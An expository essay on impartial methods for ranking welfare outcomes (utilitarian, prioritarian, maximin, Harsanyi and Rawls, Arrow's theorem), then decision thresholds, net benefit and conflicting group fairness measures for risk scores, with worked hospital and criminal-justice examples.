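Anonymity and Pareto are compatible as long as the population is finite, as it is in a hospital. They can conflict when the population is infinite. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive and negative, with everyone numbered above zero at welfare 1 and everyone else at 0. If person zero is then raised to 1, the new outcome is the old one shifted by one place, so anonymity makes the two equally good, but Pareto makes the new one better. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, therefore use a weaker condition, that rearranging two outcomes in the same way does not change which is better.

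### Three impartial methods, three answers

To choose among A, B and C, an adviser needs a method that goes beyond the Suppes–Sen rule. Three well-known methods give three different answers.

| Method | A | B | C | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the numbers | 36 | 30 | 24 | A |
| Add up their square roots | 9.16 | 9.39 | 8.49 | B |
| Look at the worst-off position | 1 | 7 | 8 | C |

Utilitarians rank outcomes by the total. Adding square roots is one version of *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Raising one person from 1 to 4 adds as much to the sum of square roots as raising another from 4 to 9. The last method is *maximin*, which makes the worst position as good as possible. Maximin alone ranks A and D equally, because the worst position in each is 1, so its supporters usually break ties by comparing the next-worst positions.

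All three methods are impartial, because none of the results would change if Pia and Rosa traded places. They differ in how much a gain to someone well off can make up for a loss to someone badly off. Many intermediate answers are possible, and a prioritarian who gave the worst-off enough extra weight would switch from B to C.

The methods also need different information about welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If we can tell who is better off than whom but not by how much, we can replace every welfare number with its square root without losing any information, because the order stays the same. But A has the higher total before the change and B has the higher total after it, so we would learn nothing about the people by adding the numbers up. The Suppes–Sen rule and maximin need only the order. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective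 Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1976) compares five sets of conditions that an "ethical observer" might adopt, which differ mainly in the information they allow. A lack of data can rule out a method, but all three would be available if we had perfect data.

### Adding a preference for equality

An adviser might try to rank more outcomes by adding a principle that most people accept, usually the *transfer principle*. Under this principle, taking some welfare from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided the gap between them shrinks. The Suppes–Sen rule cannot rank B against (6, 10, 14), but moving one unit from Quentin to Pia turns (6, 10, 14) into B, so B is better under the transfer principle.

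Combining anonymity, Pareto and the transfer principle gives *generalised Lorenz dominance*, which the economist Anthony Shorrocks introduced in 1983. To apply it, we list the people in each outcome from worst-off to best-off and keep a running total of what they have. One outcome dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The older Lorenz test works only when both outcomes have the same overall total, a restriction Shorrocks dropped. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) uses the older test to compare ways of dividing a fixed sum among claimants.

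| Running total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-off person | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Two worst-off people | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| All three | 36 | 30 | 24 |

A has the lowest figure in the first row and the highest in the last, so it neither dominates B or C nor is dominated by them. C's figure is higher than B's in the first row, equal in the second and lower in the third. The test therefore leaves all three unranked, as the Suppes–Sen rule did.

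The economist Nicolas Gravel recounts that, when two outcomes have equal totals, one Lorenz-dominates the other exactly when every planner who adds up a *concave* function of people's incomes agrees that it is at least as good. A concave function, like the square root, gives each further unit no more weight than the last. Shorrocks's version extends this to unequal totals, provided the function always rises. The plain total and the sum of square roots both meet these conditions but rank A and B differently, so the test cannot rank that pair. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) reports that the test often leaves far fewer options than the Pareto test does, but also constructs a planning problem in which it eliminates nothing.

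The test can settle a real dispute once people agree on what to count. In the liver example, Y is 30 and O is 65. If we count only the years each has left, giving the liver to Y leaves Y 40 years and O half a year, while giving it to O leaves Y 3 years and O 12, and neither outcome dominates. If we count whole lives, O dies at 65.5 and Y at 70 if Y gets the liver, while Y dies at 33 and O at 77 if O gets it. Starting with the shorter life, the running totals are 65.5 and 135.5 if Y gets the liver, and 33 and 110 if O does. Both totals are higher in the first case, so Y should get the liver. Anyone who disagrees must reject one of the three principles or deny that whole lifetimes are the right thing to count.

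Ranking outcomes gets harder when people care about more than one good, such as length of life and freedom from pain. Trannoy and Fleurbaey show that if people's preferences differ even slightly, versions of the transfer principle for several goods conflict with Pareto. An adviser then has to weaken one of the two principles before ranking anything.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi thought that impartiality, combined with a theory of rational choice under risk, leads to utilitarianism. In 1953 he described an observer who chooses between societies without knowing which person in them he will be. William Vickrey had sketched a similar idea in 1945. Mongin reconstructs Harsanyi's mature argument roughly as follows, for a society of *n* people.

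1. *Equal chance.* To judge an outcome *x*, the observer imagines a lottery that gives him a 1/*n* chance of living in *x* as each person, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. One outcome is morally better than another exactly when he prefers its lottery.
2. *Expected utility.* His preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. He therefore values a lottery at the average utility of its results: (1/*n*)[*v*(*x*, 1) + … + *v*(*x*, *n*)], where *v*(*x*, *j*) is the utility he assigns to being person *j* in *x*.
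3. *Consideration of others.* When he compares being *j* in *x* with being *j* in *y*, he agrees with *j*'s own preference. So *v*(*x*, *j*) ranks outcomes just as *j* does, and we can write it as *j*'s utility, *u<sub>j</sub>*(*x*).
4. Substituting this into step 2, the moral value of *x* is (1/*n*)[*u*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + … + *u<sub>n</sub>*(*x*)], the average of everyone's utility.
5. *Uniformity.* Every observer has the same preferences between being one person and being another, so they all arrive at the same formula.

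If the numbers in the table are utilities of this kind, A averages 12, B 10 and C 8, and the observer chooses A.

Mongin doubts the uniformity assumption. In his adaptation of a fable by La Fontaine, a rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, lighthearted shoemaker, while the shoemaker would rather be the banker, even though both may understand both lives perfectly. If observers can differ in this way, each ends up with a different sum. Mongin also questions the assumption of equal chances, since not knowing who you will be does not require you to treat every possibility as equally likely. He concludes that the argument cannot get all the way from impartiality to utilitarianism.

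Sen objected to how Harsanyi interpreted the conclusion, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe how someone chooses between gambles and need not measure how well off she is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the point with a utility equal to the square root of well-being, which describes people who are cautious about gambling with their well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 each then have more total utility than one at 10 and one at 0, although the total well-being is the same. If the numbers for Pia, Quentin and Rosa measure well-being, and utility is its square root, Harsanyi's formula favours B, and his theorem would then support prioritarianism.

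One reply is that well-being has no scale of its own for utility to misrepresent. Greaves defends Harsanyi this way in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes in a warehouse, which we can order by seeing which ones fit through the door. "Twice the size" could mean twice the edge length, face area or volume, and we are free to pick. We could likewise define amounts of well-being by how people gamble, which would make Harsanyi's conclusion utilitarian. But health economists sometimes ask instead how many years in poor health are worth one year in good health, which can produce a different scale. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but does not think it saves Harsanyi's argument.

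Harsanyi published another theorem in 1955 that doesn't need the observer. It assumes that the goodness of risky prospects, both for each person and overall, follows expected utility theory, and that Pareto applies to prospects as well as outcomes. These assumptions imply that overall goodness is a weighted sum of individual utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present it, impartiality is used only afterwards, to put everyone's utility on the same scale. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that this leaves out a kind of fairness. If two patients have equal claims to a liver, many people think that tossing a coin is better than just giving it to one of them, but on Harsanyi's assumptions it is no better.

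### Why Rawls reached maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Behind this "veil of ignorance", they pick the principles that will govern their society. Unlike Harsanyi, Rawls did not let them assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. They are choosing once, for their whole lives, and some positions may be intolerable. Rawls argued that they would therefore choose principles that make the worst position as good as possible, rather than gamble on gains they could do without.

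Refusing to use probabilities does not by itself lead to maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists several rules for choosing without them. One, proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the worst and best results, with more weight on the worst the more pessimistic the chooser is. The veil also does not settle how pessimistic to be, and the ranking depends on it. With half the weight on the worst result, A comes first, at 13 against 10.5 for B and 8 for C. With three quarters, B leads with 8.75. With nine tenths, B falls to 7.7 and C leads.

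Harsanyi replied in 1975, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin would favour the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls could answer that he meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for a doctor's choice of patient. That answer is fair, but it means a hospital adviser cannot simply apply the principle.

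Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither side has made a technical mistake about rational choice and that their models represent different moral ideals. Harsanyi's model represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility, while Rawls's represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality. Buchak (2017) proposes a middle course that keeps the equal chances but gives extra weight to the worse positions. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that her choosers need information they could not have under Rawls's ideal of impartiality.

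### When ideal advisers disagree

If ideal observers like Firth's can disagree, perhaps a fair procedure could combine their rankings. Consider three advisers.

| What the adviser does | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Adds the three numbers | A, B, C |
| Multiplies the three numbers (250, 882 and 512) | B, C, A |
| Wants everyone to have at least 8, then looks at the total | C, A, B |

All three satisfy anonymity and Pareto. If each gets one vote on each pair, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century that majority votes can form a cycle like this.

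Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. With at least three options and at least two people to rank them, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible set of individual rankings;
- it always produces a complete and consistent ranking;
- it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does;
- its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
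- no single person's preferences always prevail.

Economists usually apply the theorem to voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also covers conflicting rankings of values. When combining patients' welfare, we can escape the theorem by comparing how much each patient gains or how badly off each one is. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, doubts that we can do the same with moral views. We can sensibly say that curing Ron's headaches would improve his life more than a bigger television would, but it would be odd to decide between helping the hungry and protecting the environment by asking which would give Ron more "moral satisfaction".

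Adler considers the theory that one option is morally better than another because ideal advisers would prefer it. He assumes that the advisers count equally and allows both their rankings and the combined ranking to be incomplete. If any pattern of disagreement is possible and there are more than two options, only one method of combining the rankings meets his conditions. Under this method, which he calls the Unanimity Rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser finds it at least as good. If one adviser strictly prefers A and another strictly prefers B, then neither option is better and they are not equally good. For the three advisers above, the rule ranks D last and leaves A, B and C unranked relative to one another.

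Some disagreements may be impossible for ideal advisers. Adler doubts that any of them would prefer more torture of babies to less, but finds it easy to believe that they would differ over whether physical injury, lost liberty or pain is worst. If their disagreements are limited enough, majority voting can give a consistent ranking. Suppose the panel consists of advisers who use the total, the square roots and the worst-off position. When the outcomes are ordered from least to most equal, as A, B, C, each adviser likes an outcome less the further it is from her favourite. Majority voting then ranks B first, A second and C last. But Adler shows that if ideal advisers could disagree in every possible way about enough other questions, and if the same pattern of preferences must always produce the same result, the Unanimity Rule applies again, even to this panel.

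One could instead let the ranking of two options depend on how people rank the others. The Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place on each person's list. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, fifteen people rank four options, and one option beats another by 52 points to 51. If one person then reorders her list without changing which of those two she ranks higher, the result reverses. Adler thinks this is the wrong way to compare moral value, since whether a policy that promotes happiness is better than one that protects liberty should not depend on whether a health policy is also an option. But he admits that the Unanimity Rule leaves so much unranked that some people may accept this dependence.

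Choosing how to combine moral views is therefore a moral decision too. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues this against the hope that machines could avoid moral theory by following people's collective preferences. Someone still has to decide whose views count, how to collect them and how to combine them. In one example, a system must decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. If preserving history takes priority over everything else, the system must leave the photograph up. If it adds up points for every consideration and permits any action with a positive total, it may either leave the photograph up or remove it. Even if surveys supply the weights, they do not determine which of these methods to use.

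### Advising with an incomplete ranking

Sen thought it was a mistake to expect a complete ranking. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he gave the example of Nero playing his fiddle while Rome burned. We may not know exactly how to compare Nero's delight with the suffering of other Romans, but we can conclude that the fire reduced total welfare, because every plausible comparison gives that result.

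In Sen's *The Idea of Justice* (2009), three children claim a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. Sen thought that each claim rests on a serious and impartial reason, and that there may be no way to show that one of them must win. But all three reasons count against smashing the flute. He concluded that an adviser should recommend what all the reasonable rankings support and say openly where they differ. In the example with Pia, Quentin and Rosa, the adviser would recommend against D and report that there is a reasonable case for each of A, B and C.

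Sen also distinguished two reasons for leaving a gap in a ranking. We may not have finished thinking or gathering evidence, in which case the gap may close. Or we may have good grounds for thinking that neither option is better and that they are not equal. Neither kind of gap has to prevent a decision. Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better, should have eaten either one. A committee that must act can likewise choose any option that is not ranked below another, as long as it does not pretend that the ranking determined its choice.

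Decision makers can also extend a partial ranking with judgments they have already made. *Capturing Preferences for Inequality Aversion in Decision Support* (Karsu, Morton and Argyris, 2017) starts from generalised Lorenz dominance and adds such judgments, for example a policy statement that one distribution is better than another. If a hospital declares distribution B better than distribution A, then for consistency any distribution that dominates B must also be better than any that A dominates. The added rankings depend on the hospital's values, but the hospital does not need to adopt a complete theory to use them.

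The weak point in Sen's proposal is the word "reasonable". Impartiality rules out giving Pia's welfare double weight because of who she is, but whether to exclude maximin because of Harsanyi's antibiotic case is a value choice. The more rankings an adviser accepts as reasonable, the less often they all agree. If she accepts both the total and maximin, and counts only the years each patient has left, she can't make a recommendation about Y and O.

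## What the mathematics of prediction shows: error costs and conflicting measures of fairness

An adviser who cannot rank patients Y and O could instead predict how long each would live with and without the liver, then give the surgeon the figures and leave the ranking to him. Many advisory systems work roughly like this, producing a risk score but no recommendation. In the 1950s philosophers of science argued about whether scientists can keep values out of their work in this way, and their arguments also apply to risk scores.

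### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists must make value judgments because they have to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Many researchers test at the 5 per cent level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when there is nothing to find, but Rudner pointed out that this figure is only a convention.

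The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the problem *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, which is more serious when the error would have worse consequences. Wavell objected that Rudner's argument covers only applied science, where people accept hypotheses for social or medical purposes. That may be right, but the argument would still cover a transplant adviser, whose purpose is medical.

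Jeffrey (1956) gave a better reply in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that a physician might give to children and a vet might give to pet monkeys. The physician needs to be much surer than the vet that it contains no active virus. A scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot suit both of them, so she should tell them how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide. Jeffrey admitted that this does not look much like real science. Physics books, for example, print Maxwell's equations as laws without stating how probable they are.

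Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 per cent, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgments. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the weightiest against his view. His answer works for beliefs, since someone can be 90 per cent confident of rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. It works less well for a published number, because somebody has to decide that the number is good enough to publish.

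In practice, value judgments enter before anyone calculates a probability, as the philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She describes a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists that regulators used to set limits on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. The toxicologists fed dioxin to rats and looked for tumours in slides of their livers. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different tumour counts each time. The seven experts on the 1990 panel could not agree and settled cases by majority vote. A pathologist who classes every borderline slide as healthy makes dioxin look safer and so risks weak regulation, while one who classes them all as cancerous risks needless costs to industry. Either choice affects any probability later calculated from the counts.

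Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that it is not enough for the scientist to report her uncertainty about the slides too, for two reasons. First, often nobody knows how large the uncertainty is. Researchers who study causes of death rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and the error rates are not well known. Second, an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody must judge whether it is good enough, which starts a regress. The regress seems less serious, because each step usually matters less than the one before. Few decisions depend on whether a risk is 30 or 31 per cent, but mislabelled data can shift the estimated risk much further than that. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, without assuming that they report in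 any one form.

Jeffrey's reply partly holds for an adviser that outputs only a score. Two hospitals that disagree about how bad it is to miss a dying patient can use the same score with different thresholds for acting, so the developer doesn't have to settle that disagreement for them. But the developer has already chosen what the score predicts, which records to trust, and how to label doubtful cases.

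Scores that are accurate on average can also put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 300 in each group need treatment. One group has good records, so the system can give 200 of its members a score of 90 per cent and the other 800 a score of 15 per cent. The other group's records are so thin that everyone in it gets 30 per cent. Both sets of scores are accurate on average, but a hospital that fills 200 places from the highest score down will give them all to the group with good records. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes this effect and raises the possibility of reporting a suggested ranking beside the scores, though the system would then be making recommendations again.

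### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Whoever uses a score must decide how high it has to be before they act on it. Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a patient will die within three months without a transplant, and the hospital must decide whether to treat the case as urgent. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false positive and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a false negative, each compared with making the right decision.

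1. If the hospital acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>.
2. If it does not act, it is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>.
3. Acting is better when *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub> is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>.
4. Rearranging, the hospital should act when *p* is greater than *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

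If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. If the two are equally bad, it is 50 per cent.

The 50 per cent threshold is the "more likely than not" standard that Justice Harlan defended for private lawsuits. If convicting an innocent person is 9 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a criminal court should convict only above 90 per cent. Douglas notes that emergency rooms weigh the errors the other way, accepting many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Some users of tools that predict reoffending also treat a miss as the worse error. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates that a miss is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which would put the threshold between 28 per cent and about 6 per cent. A defendant can therefore face one weighting of the two errors at a bail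 hearing and the opposite weighting at trial.

The rule also works in reverse. A hospital that acts when the predicted risk reaches 25 per cent in effect treats a miss as 3 times as bad as a false alarm, even if it chose 25 because it was a round number.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a more general version of the rule, with a value for each of the four possible outcomes, and explains why those values are hard to set. Detaining someone needlessly may violate her rights as well as make her worse off, and philosophers don't agree on how to weigh the two together. Mistakes also affect other people, such as a defendant's family or a later victim. A decision maker who dislikes risk, or who gives priority to the badly off, may not want to minimize expected cost at all. Long thinks these are reasons to argue about where the threshold should be, but a decision maker still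 needs one.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a way of stating the weight openly. In decision curve analysis, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, the *net benefit* of using a test at threshold *t* is

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of patients. The fraction *t* / (1 − *t*) equals *C*<sub>FP</sub> / *C*<sub>FN</sub>, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as patients correctly found. At a threshold of 10 per cent, nine false alarms cancel out one ill patient found.

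Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a hospital can choose between two tests. The last two columns give the net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| Policy | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | If a miss is 9 times as bad | If both errors are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use test A | 90 | 210 | 67 | −120 |
| Use test B | 60 | 20 | 58 | 40 |
| Treat everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | −800 |
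| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Test A is better if a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If the errors are equally bad, test B is better, and using test A is worse than treating nobody. Test A becomes the better test when a miss is a little over 6 times as bad as a false alarm. A decision curve plots these results for a range of thresholds, so a doctor or patient can see which policy does best at the weight she thinks is right. With a risk score, the analyst counts again at each threshold, because the set of flagged patients changes.

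The reader of the curve still has to choose the weight. The curve also combines all patients, so a test could have the highest net benefit even if most of its mistakes were about women.

### Measures that compare groups

Auditors compare statistics called *group fairness measures* between groups to detect bias and find out who bears the mistakes. In the table, a person "turns out positive" if the predicted event happens to her, and a group's *base rate* is the share of its members who turn out positive.

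| Measure | What must be the same in each group |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Among people with a given score, the share who turn out positive |
| Predictive parity | Among flagged people, the share who turn out positive (the *positive predictive value*, or PPV) |
| Equal false positive rates | Among people who turn out negative, the share the system flags |
| Equal false negative rates | Among people who turn out positive, the share the system fails to flag |
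| Statistical parity | Among all members of the group, the share the system flags |

A stricter version of calibration also requires each score to match the actual rate, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent turn out positive. An auditor checks calibration or PPV by grouping people by score and looking up their outcomes, and checks the error rates by grouping people by outcome and looking up their scores.

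Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. If the threshold is 50 per cent, and most flagged people in one group score around 90 while most in the other score around 55, flags will be right more often in the first group, even though each score is accurate. Few people defend statistical parity as a test of risk scores, because a system that made no mistakes would fail it whenever the groups' base rates differed. Chouldechova thinks it is better suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require an employer or college to take equal proportions of each group.

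### Why the measures conflict

People who want a system to be fair might hope that it could pass all these tests. Usually it cannot. Chouldechova showed this with an identity that holds for any group and any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The identity follows from counting. Of the people who turn out positive, a fraction 1 − FNR are true positives. There are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for each true positive, and dividing the number of false positives by the number of people who turn out negative gives the FPR.

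For example, two groups might have base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, the system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 80 per cent and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40 per cent.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Turn out positive | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 300 | 120 |
| False negatives | 200 | 80 |
| False positives | 75 | 30 |
| Turn out negative | 500 | 800 |
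| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

A flagged person is equally likely to turn out positive in either group, and the system misses the same share of positive people in both. Yet people who turn out negative are four times as likely to have been flagged in group 1 as in group 2. The factor of four comes from the base rates alone, since group 1 has one positive person for every negative person, and group 2 has one for every four negative people.

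The developer could equalize the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. If she flags another 90 people in group 2 who turn out negative, that group's false positive rate rises to 15 per cent, but its PPV drops to 50 per cent while group 1's stays at 80. If she instead lowers group 1's false positive rate to 3.75 per cent and keeps its PPV at 80, the system can find only 75 of the 500 positive people in that group and misses the other 85 per cent.

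Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

- the scores satisfy the stricter version of calibration in each group;
- people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group;
- people who turn out negative have the same average score in each group.

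No scoring method can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. To see why, let *x* be the average score of positive people and *y* that of negative people, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. In a group with base rate *p*, the overall average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, so (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). This equation can hold for two different values of *p* only if *y* is 0 and *x* is 1, which means that every prediction is certain and correct.

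The exceptions are of little practical help. Perfect prediction is unattainable in most of medicine and law. When base rates are equal, a developer can always meet the conditions by giving everyone the same score, but such a score is useless for telling people apart. The theorem applies to a panel of judges as much as to a computer, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions nearly perfect. How much this matters depends on how far apart the base rates are. If those in the worked example were 22 and 20 per cent, the false positive rates would be about 4.2 and 3.75 per cent, a difference few people would object to. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, cite experiments by Bell and colleagues on 18 real datasets,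 which found many models that nearly satisfied several conflicting measures when small differences were allowed. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, avoid the theorem by replacing calibration with a weaker condition called Spanning. They show that a system can meet it together with equal error rates even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

### Whether the measures track unfairness

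In 2016 journalists and the makers of COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending, disagreed about whether it was biased because they relied on different measures. If each measure captures a requirement of fairness, the mathematics implies that almost any system will be unfair in some way. Several philosophers have replied that most of the measures do not capture fairness.

Long argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, with an example about grading. A teacher has two sections of 30 students. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. When she gives a B, she is right 80 per cent of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are mistakes, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are mistakes. The false positive rate, meaning the share of students deserving an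 A who got a B, is therefore 10 per cent in section 1 and 40 per cent in section 2. Filbert, one of the four misgraded students in section 2, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long thinks Filbert can fairly complain about his grade but not about his section, because the teacher used the same standard for everyone and would presumably have misjudged his paper in section 1 too.

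He adds that equal false positive rates usually require different thresholds for different groups. If the base rates differ and the scores are calibrated, equalizing those rates requires treating some people more harshly than others who carry the same risk. In his view, different thresholds can be right when mistakes harm one group more. Pretrial detention may do more damage to black defendants and their communities, for example, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining them. But that justification comes from the error costs in the threshold rule, not from base rates.

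Long does think that fairness requires calibration, as long as the thresholds are right. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 per cent for black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8. She then detains black defendants at a lower risk of rearrest than white defendants, just as if she had deliberately set a lower threshold for them.

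Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, giving an example in which nobody could be treated unfairly. People receive coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then go at random into one of two rooms. A system uses each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 50 per cent. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 75 per cent and 8 with coins labelled 12.5 per cent. Room B has 10 people with 60 per cent coins and 10 with 40 per cent coins. If the coins land heads at their labelled rates, each room has 10 heads.

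| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Share predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The system takes no account of the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Yet it passes only one of the eleven fairness measures that Hedden collected from the literature, calibration. It fails the other ten because Room B has more close calls, even though the rooms have equal base rates. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

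The example is convincing for rooms, but rooms are not much like races or sexes. Hedden concedes that race and gender affect which features people have, while nobody has a history of oppressing the people in room B. He also allows that failing a measure may be evidence of unfairness elsewhere. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They hold that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints.

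The legal scholar Deborah Hellman takes error rates more seriously than Long does. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is mostly about how to treat him. She focuses on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. She thinks a difference in this ratio between groups is good reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it, because the data may be biased or the system may be adding to an earlier injustice. She prefers to address the problem by improving prediction, even if the developer has to use race to do it. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for black ones, and a system that ignores race cannot make that distinction.

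Hellman and Hedden disagree less than they first appear to, since both treat an unequal error rate as evidence of a possible problem. That is probably the best way to use these measures. An auditor who finds false positive rates of 15 and 3.75 per cent should ask where the base rates came from before deciding whether the system is biased.

Calibration needs the same caution. In the hospital example with thin records, the scores were perfectly calibrated, yet one group got none of the places. A developer who wanted to exclude a group could deliberately produce the same result by ignoring information that distinguishes its members from one another. In an abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel says that calibration is generally desirable but gives little assurance that decisions are equitable.

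### What people assume about the data

Long's teacher knows which grades her students deserved, and Hedden's coins are labelled with their true chances, but real auditors have only records. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the *construct space*, the qualities that a decision maker cares about, from the *observed space*, the features that she can record. For example, whether someone will commit another crime is in the construct space, and whether the police arrest him is in the observed space. Nobody can observe the construct space, so people have to make assumptions about how the two are related. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes the two extreme assumptions, or "worldviews", that Friedler and colleagues considered.

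People who hold the worldview called "what you see is what you get" believe that the records closely match the qualities. They accept that the base rate is 50 per cent in group 1 and 20 per cent in group 2, and see the gap in false positive rates as a by-product. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) connects equal calibration with this worldview, because calibrating a score means treating recorded differences between groups as real. Under the worldview called "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the qualities that matter. Its supporters blame the 30-point difference in base rates on how people made the records, and object that a calibrated score reproduces it.

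Whether two groups reoffend equally often is a factual question that better research might answer. Until then, an auditor has to make an assumption that could be wrong. If she trusts biased records, the system will punish a group for how closely the police watch it. If she corrects records that were accurate, the system will underestimate real risks, and some of the resulting victims may belong to the same group. Which mistake she should be more careful to avoid depends on how bad each would be, so choosing a fairness measure also involves inductive risk.

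Dai and Xiao would keep conflicting measures of fairness as separate aims instead of making anyone choose one. They would also decide how much inconsistency to tolerate and record whose values each measure expresses. Their main reason is that people mean different things by fairness, so dropping a measure leaves some people unrepresented. They also argue that a single measure captures only part of what fairness means, and that training a model on several conflicting measures stops it from exploiting the quirks of any one.

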